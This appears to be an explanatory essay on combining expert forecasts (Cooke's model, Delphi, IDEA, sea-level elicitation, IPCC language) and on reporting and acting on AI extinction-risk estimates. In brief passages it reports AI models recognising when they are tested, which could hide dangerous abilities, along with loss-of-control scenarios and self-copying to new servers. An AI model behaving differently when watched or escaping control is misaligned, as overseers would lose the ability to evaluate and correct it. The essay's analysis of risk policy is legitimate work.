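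For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well the results fit. If s is the share of n true answers that fell in an interval and p is the share that should have, the mismatch is

2n × sum of s × ln(s / p)

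The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, so higher scores are better.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added a score for informativeness, which rises as the ranges narrow. It measures how far an expert's probabilities depart from an even spread over all the plausible values. For a quantity that could be anything from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 10, 30 and 60 scores about 0.4, while one who gives 25, 30 and 35 scores about 1.8.

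Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. An expert might otherwise gain influence by pretending to be more certain, but the cutoff means that experts who want the most influence do best in the long run by reporting what they believe.

Suppose we test three experts on ten seed questions. Perfect results would put as close as possible to 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 answers in the four intervals.

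| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Carla | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 53% |

Ben's ranges are the narrowest, but six of the ten answers fell outside them. With a cutoff of 0.01, he gets no weight. Suppose the three experts give probabilities of 20%, 1% and 5% that the sea will rise by more than a metre. Equal weights give a combined probability of 8.7%, while Cooke's weights give 0.47 × 20 + 0.53 × 5, or about 12%. Repeating the calculation for every height gives the combined distribution.

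### Do performance weights work better?

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 32 of them, but this test favors performance weights because it uses the same seed questions to set the weights and score the results. They therefore set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored both methods on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

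The score used to compare the methods multiplies calibration by informativeness. On the questions held back, performance weights had about 75% of the calibration score of equal weights but were twice as informative, so they scored higher overall by giving narrower, slightly less reliable ranges. That trade-off is good for someone who has to set a budget, but someone worried about a catastrophe may prefer the wider ranges, since missing an extreme outcome could do far more harm than preparing for one that never comes.

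Performance weights also seem to improve single best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved on a simple average of the experts' medians by 58%, while the median of the equally weighted distribution improved on it by 29%.

Cooke has taken part in much of this testing, and other researchers have been less impressed. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, and Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. They left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the result on the omitted question.

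Cooke replies that this procedure is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads half the time, so the two deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, heads outnumber tails, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens in reverse with a missing head, so the weighted forecast always looks worse than it should. The reply is convincing about that procedure, but we still need a large test by people with no stake in the method.

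The method also takes a lot of work. Hanea and Nane, who set it out in detail in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it "fairly demanding". A more basic objection is that skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the questions that matter. Researchers can test this only on other questions with known answers.

### Delphi and IDEA

Cooke's model doesn't require the experts to talk to each other. The Delphi method, which researchers at the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s, has them answer in several rounds. After each round, they see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction as the method's main principles. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague or change their minds without embarrassment.

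A newer version is IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts study the material, make private estimates, discuss the differences, and then make second private estimates. The organisers combine these, so the experts don't have to agree. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. For each quantity, the experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. People seem to be less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they have to produce a 90% range.

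Researchers have begun to use IDEA for AI risk, on much narrower questions than extinction. In the study just mentioned, cybersecurity experts saw the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical AI system could solve, then estimated the probability that criminals using it would succeed in developing and deploying malware. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked nine experts about each step in several kinds of attack. One ransomware model had ten steps and five levels of AI ability, so it needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The organisers used experts they could easily reach, so the panel was not representative, but the questions were about kinds of events that have happened many times, and later data could show which answers were wrong.

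*Scalable Delphi* tests whether language models could replace the human panel at much lower cost. But copies of one model would share its errors, so using more of them would add little evidence.

### What glaciologists did when their models ran out

Climate scientists have tested their models of global temperature against decades of observations. They can't do the same for the collapse of a great ice sheet, because nobody has observed such a collapse.

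An ice sheet gains ice from snowfall and loses it when the surface melts and when glaciers flow into the sea. The flow depends on how slippery the rock beneath is, on warm ocean currents, and on floating shelves that hold the glaciers back. If the shelves break up, tall ice cliffs might collapse under their own weight and expose taller ones behind them. Glaciologists disagree about how important this process, called marine ice-cliff instability, will be.

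The disagreement makes a large difference to estimates of Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* compares a 2013 study with a median of about 2 cm, a 2015 study with a median of about 12 cm, and a 2016 study that included ice-cliff collapse and had a mean of 64 cm. The 2016 study's mean was 105 cm when its authors assumed that the sea had been higher in a warm period about three million years ago.

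In early 2018 Bamber and colleagues held two-day workshops in Washington and near London, with 22 glaciologists in all. They invited people who had published on the subject in the previous five years or so, and avoided inviting several from the same research group. Nine other invitees couldn't or didn't want to come.

The glaciologists estimated snowfall, meltwater and ice flow for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They considered two scenarios, with warming of 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. Because each scenario fixed the temperature, their estimates didn't depend on their views about emissions or climate sensitivity.

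The experts also estimated how the processes were linked. For example, they gave the chance that meltwater would exceed their 95th percentile if ice flow from Greenland did. That chance would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but many experts put it higher because the same warm conditions could drive both. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reanalysed the answers for 5°C of warming. Ignoring the links gave a 1% chance that the ice sheets would add more than 2 metres to sea level by 2100, while including them gave 4.8%.

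All 22 experts answered 16 seed questions. Bamber and colleagues left out two experts' answers because they had misread some of the definitions. Of the other 20, only eight had a calibration score above 0.01. *Iceman Cometh*, a commentary in *Resources* defending the study, notes that this proportion is usual because experts seldom have training in giving probabilities. The lowest calibration score was about 0.00000001, while informativeness varied by less than a factor of three, so calibration largely decided the weights.

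Two of the eight experts received 58% of the weight between them. For 5°C of warming, one expected the ice sheets to add an average of 79 cm to sea level by 2100, and the other expected 43 cm. Despite this reliance on two experts, Bamber and colleagues found that removing any one expert or seed question changed the combined result by less than the experts differed from each other.

Leaving out the other twelve experts affected the estimate more than how the eight were weighted. For the eight, the median contribution by 2100 was 46 cm with equal weights and 43 cm with performance weights. A simpler calculation that ignored the links gave 81 cm with equal weights for all 20 and 51 cm with performance weights.

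These are the performance-weighted results for the ice sheets' contribution, after adding the rate of loss from 2000 to 2010:

| Warming by 2100 | Year | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2100 | 3 cm | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 2100 | 7 cm | 51 cm | 178 cm |
| 2°C | 2200 | 5 cm | 72 cm | 231 cm |
| 5°C | 2200 | 5 cm | 130 cm | 750 cm |

Seawater also expands as it warms, and smaller glaciers melt. With these included, the 95th percentile for total sea level rise in 2100 was above 2 metres in the hotter scenario, and Bamber and colleagues recommended that planners consider rises of that size. In the IPCC's 2013 assessment, the 83rd percentile for the ice sheets' contribution in 2100 under high emissions was 35 cm, while the experts' was 102 cm.

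In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC showed the experts' ranges separately from its main projections, beside projections that included ice-cliff collapse, and used lighter shading to mark low confidence. It described the spread between the methods as "deep uncertainty", caused by disagreement about which conceptual models are right. It also used the experts' ranges as one of four ways to estimate when the sea will have risen by 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. Policymakers could therefore see both the rise expected from better-understood processes and how much worse specialists thought it could be.

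Models have since replaced expert judgment for some of these forecasts. ICCI's *Antarctic Ice Sheet Monitoring Informs Better Near-Term Sea-Level Rise Adaptation Plans* (2026) describes a June 2026 study in *Nature*, which found that the current rate of Antarctic ice loss is a good guide to Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise until about 2055, whether emissions are high or low. After that, the projections become much less certain. PIK's *Antarctica’s future beyond 2100* (2025) describes a study that combined models with historical observations and found the long-term collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet virtually certain under high emissions. The study estimated that Antarctica could add up to 6 metres to sea levels by 2300.

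The period around 2100 is still the hardest to forecast. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises an April paper which warns that models can't adequately represent some processes and that planning for at least a metre of sea-level rise this century may be necessary. Nobody will know for decades whether the 2018 estimates for 2100 were good.

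Even a mature science, then, relies on expert opinion for questions its models can't answer. But the glaciologists had much more knowledge and data than AI forecasters do. They agreed on which processes matter, had measured all of them for years, and could write seed questions about the glaciers they were forecasting. Even so, *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that experts are hard to calibrate on events that nobody has observed and that depend on poorly understood processes. Both conditions apply to AI catastrophe.

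### What seed questions could serve for AI risk?

Good seed questions for AI would cover every part of the problem, not only what the systems can do. They could include facts about the past, as long as the experts didn't already know them.

| Part of the problem | Possible seed question |
|---|---|
| What AI systems will be able to do | What time horizon will METR report for a particular company's next model? |
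| Whether people can make them safe | In what share of test runs did a new model break its instructions, in results that the testers haven't yet published? |
| How institutions will respond | How many months passed between a particular industrial disaster and the first new law about it? |
| How badly it could end | How long did a particular region take to restore power after a major blackout? |

Questions about test results are the easiest to write, so a careless organiser would write too many of them. The calibration score is calculated as if each answer were independent of the others. Suppose all ten seed questions are about test results, and unexpectedly fast progress pushes four of the answers above a specialist's 95th percentile. If two of the other six fall below the specialist's median and four above it, the calibration score is about 0.006. That is below the cutoff Bamber and colleagues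 used, so the specialist would lose all influence for what may have been a single mistake about the pace of progress.

The classical model is also designed for quantities, such as a growth rate or a delay in months, so it would suit the inputs to a model of AI risk better than a direct question about the probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions would therefore probably not change the pooled estimate of extinction risk much, and no one could tell whether the change had made it more accurate.

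Seed questions would still be worth asking, because they would show how overconfident the experts are. If most AI specialists' ranges proved too narrow, as most of the glaciologists' did, readers would have good reason to widen the ranges the specialists give for harder questions.

### When not to pool

Pooling makes sense when people are estimating the same thing in roughly the same way and differ because of incomplete information or ordinary error. The two glaciologists with the most weight were adding up the same physical processes, and their estimates differed by less than a factor of two, so a combined estimate fairly summarizes their views.

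In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI risk, 22 people took part in eight weeks of discussion. Afterwards, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The mean of the two is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, but hardly any participant would defend either figure as their own. The mean also depends on whom the organisers invited. With twice as many sceptics, each group's median would stay the same, but the mean weighted by group size would fall to 6.7%.

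When experts have split into two camps, it is better to report each camp's estimate, its size, and what the camps disagree about. Signs of a split include a gap in the middle of the answers and different reasons on either side of it. Readers can't see either sign if a survey publishes only its median or mean.

Someone who needs one number for a calculation can still make one, provided they state how much they trust each camp. If w is the chance that the concerned group is right, then

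probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

A reader who sides with the sceptics but gives the concerned group a 10% chance of being right should use a combined estimate of 2.1%, nearly all of which comes from the view they think is probably wrong. Anyone who disagrees with the 10% can replace it with their own figure.

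## How to report and act on a forecast without a model

A reader who sees only a pooled figure such as 2.1% can't tell whether it came from measurements or guesses. IPCC assessments mix well-tested findings with expert opinion, so their authors follow written rules for showing readers which is which.

### Confidence and likelihood

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives the panel's authors two scales. One of them, confidence, describes how well the evidence supports a finding. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then judge their confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula turns the two grades into a confidence level, and readers shouldn't treat confidence as a probability.

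Likelihood is a probability, which authors can express in fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may use the likelihood scale only when they know enough:

| What the authors know | What they may report |
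|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them | The grades for evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| The direction of a change, or its rough size | Confidence, where possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range where possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability, or a full set of probabilities | The probability, provided that confidence is high or very high |

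Extinction caused by AI belongs in the first row because forecasts of it have no tested model behind them. Mastrandrea and colleagues accept expert opinion, including formal surveys, as a source of probabilities, but the last row also requires high confidence in the result. An IPCC author would therefore write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

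The IPCC was still using both scales in 2022, according to *Uncertainty* (2022). But *Confident, likely, or both?* mentions critics who complained that authors applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear. The likelihood terms are also too coarse for forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the college graduates' 1 in 30 million would both count as "exceptionally unlikely", though the first is more than 100,000 times the second.

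### Rewriting the headline

"Experts see a 5% chance of extinction" leaves out who answered, what they were answering, how much they disagreed and what they based their answers on. A fuller version would be:

> In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question had no deadline. The median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. They gave personal judgments, because nobody has a tested model of this risk. The evidence is limited and agreement is low.

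A newspaper with room for one line could write "AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of human extinction or disempowerment". Calling the outcome "very unlikely" because the median estimate of 5% falls within that term's range would mistakenly present a median opinion as an assessed probability.

Mastrandrea and colleagues note that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest reporting both figures. They also want authors to judge a condition separately from its consequences. Anyone reporting the LEAP panel's 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 should therefore say that the figure assumes rapid progress, and treat the chance of rapid progress as a separate question.

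A single probability also hides how much the expert knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 17%. At least two sides are blank, which leaves up to 67% possible. If asked for a single probability, you might say 33%, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. Lohn calls the 17% Belief and the 67% Plausibility, and the gap between them comes from ignorance about the three unseen sides.

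In Lohn's scheme, the probability depends only on the balance of the evidence:

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

Lohn suggests asking experts for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability, because the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. An expert who rates the evidence for a catastrophe at 0.25 and the evidence against it at 0.75 arrives at 25%, but so does an expert who knows almost nothing and rates them at 0.001 and 0.003.

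The extra questions take little effort and are worth asking, but the arithmetic for combining the answers is less useful. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to "don't know", their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to "no catastrophe", their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results, and that experts may be no more accurate with these numbers than with probabilities.

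### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is AI's nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such numbers are too unreliable for policy.

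The report's section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The section gives no probability for them. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider these scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention given how severe they could be. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave, and how people will deploy them. They do give numerical forecasts of AI capabilities, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which can be checked against events fairly soon.

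Bengio and colleagues give no probability of losing control of AI, which is consistent with the IPCC's rules. But "some experts" could mean 3% of the field or 40%, and "likely enough to deserve attention" could mean one in a thousand or one in three. They could have added the spread of answers from a survey without endorsing its median. Their account of why experts disagree is more useful, because readers can follow new evidence on each cause.

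The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, so parts of it are already outdated. For example, it gives METR's earlier estimate that the length of task AI can manage doubles every seven months.

### When a disagreement matters to the decision

Two people who put a risk at 1% and 10% may still agree on what to do. As in the earlier example of a safety rule, a precaution is worth taking if

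probability × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Suppose a programme would cost $2,000 per American and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI.

| Probability of extinction | Expected benefit per person | Worth $2,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | Yes |
| 1% | $10,000 | Yes |
| 0.01% | $100 | No |

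The answer changes at 0.2%. The XPT's AI specialists, at 3%, and its superforecasters, at 0.38%, would therefore both accept the programme. The sceptics in the 2023 project, at 0.12%, would reject it. If it cost $50,000 per person, the answer would change at 5%, and people at 1% and 10% would then have something to argue about. (The calculation ignores timing. A risk that is decades away would justify spending less now.)

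The economist Charles Jones uses the same value of life in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) to calculate how much spending a given risk justifies. He assumes that the risk comes once, after ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, a 1% risk justifies spending 15.8% of national income every year for the ten years, and a 0.5% risk justifies 8.3%. Jones's equation also gives about 40% for a 10% risk, and nothing for a risk below about 0.24%. These figures don't count the lives of future generations.

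These figures depend heavily on the guess about how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of national income, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026). In about a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did little to reduce it. A government may therefore learn more from testing whether a precaution works than from another survey about the risk.

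A forecast may also be low because the forecaster expects people to take precautions. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, points out that if we were sure of deflecting any asteroid that threatened us, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but we would still need to deflect it. XPT forecasters who gave low estimates often assumed regulation or caution, so anyone who cites those estimates as a reason not to regulate AI is arguing against part of their basis. Surveys could avoid this confusion by asking for the risk both with and without a particular policy.

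### Choosing a plan under deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities or on which model is right. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND helped develop, starts with possible plans instead of a forecast. Analysts work out how each plan would perform in many futures and look for those in which it fails. They then try to repair the plan, and prefer a plan that does acceptably well across most futures even if it isn't the best in any of them.

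Suppose that resilience measures, such as backup power and faster vaccine production, cost $500 per person, save $600 in ordinary disasters and remove 2% of the risk of extinction from AI. A ban on the most advanced AI costs $20,000 per person in lost growth and removes half of the risk. With a life again worth $10 million, these invented figures give the following net benefits per person, compared with doing nothing:

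| Plan | Risk is 10% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | $20,100 | $2,100 | $120 |
| Ban | $480,000 | $30,000 | −$19,500 |

Resilience beats doing nothing in all three futures, which is one meaning of "robust". Another is that a plan keeps regret small, where regret is how far the chosen plan falls short of the best one. The ban's largest regret is $19,620, if the risk is 0.01%. Resilience could fall short by $459,900, if the risk is 10%. Two people who want a robust plan can therefore choose different ones, depending on which failure they most want to avoid.

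A plan that can change later may suit both of them. A town unsure whether the sea will rise by one metre or two can build a wall for one metre on foundations strong enough for two. Similarly, a government could pay for resilience now and draft a ban that would take effect if AI systems passed a test of dangerous abilities. However, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the test could miss a dangerous ability.

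### The precautionary principle

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment from threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is a mild form of the precautionary principle. Stronger forms require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

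The main objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed, is that precautions have risks too. If the strong principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both releasing a new medicine and withholding it. Slowing down AI could delay treatments that would save many lives. Jones found in earlier work that if AI reduces mortality, people might reasonably accept a fairly large one-time risk of extinction to get it.

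The objection succeeds against the strong form, which can't guide anyone if it rules out every option. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which already calls for cost-effective measures. A defender can add that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is a good reason to count extinction as a very large loss, but we still need to ask how likely it is and whether the precaution would prevent it. Governments that wait for better answers may leave people unprotected, while those that act early may end up with measures that don't work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma."

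### What governments should do

Some people think that a non-trivial probability from informed people is enough to justify expensive precautions. Jones, for example, says that even a 1% risk would justify action on a large economic scale. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues go much further in *The Problem* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. They expect human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, and call for an aggressive policy response. They quote Hinton as saying that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another occasion that the risk was more than 50%. Since he has given both figures, the case for precautions shouldn't rely heavily on either one alone.

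Jones should change his mind if the risk proved to be well below his threshold of about 0.24%, or if spending did little to reduce it. Survey results would hardly change Bensinger and colleagues' view, because it rests on an argument about how superhuman AI would behave. To change it, researchers would need to show that they could reliably control the goals of AI systems with methods that kept working as the systems became more capable.

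Others favour measures that are worthwhile under many views of the risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to be central. They take the technology seriously but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how quickly it transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes it unwise to rely only on making each model safe. Bengio and colleagues' examples of resilience include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats.

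Many of these measures would be worth funding just to deal with ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics, so people who disagree about extinction can support them. But much of resilience is recovery from disaster, which is impossible if nobody survives. The case for making resilience the main defence therefore depends partly on institutions having time to react. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in the first tests. If agents started to produce good research without help, institutions might have much less time, and resilience alone would look less adequate. Evidence that hospitals and power companies could contain fast AI-driven attacks would strengthen the case for resilience.

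In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, because unreliable numbers can't justify restrictions. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they discuss why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low.

Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the risk, as the essay also claims. Englander would also choose policies that help across a range of estimates, but wants them to work if the risk is high. This is a fair criticism, because requiring a policy to be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible rules out any policy whose only benefit is reducing that risk. The same standard would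 rule out buying a smoke alarm. Uncertainty about AI doesn't refute the burden of proof, however, because that is a political principle.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extinction forecasts could in theory become reliable, though they don't expect it. A tested theory of when AI systems escape control would answer their main objection, and a long record of smaller failures that grew worse as systems became more capable would partly answer it. They already accept forecasts of measurable milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. A government could therefore write a restriction that applies only to systems that can copy themselves to new servers without help. It would still have to justify the restriction to the people it affects, but it could cite a demonstrated ability instead of anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.
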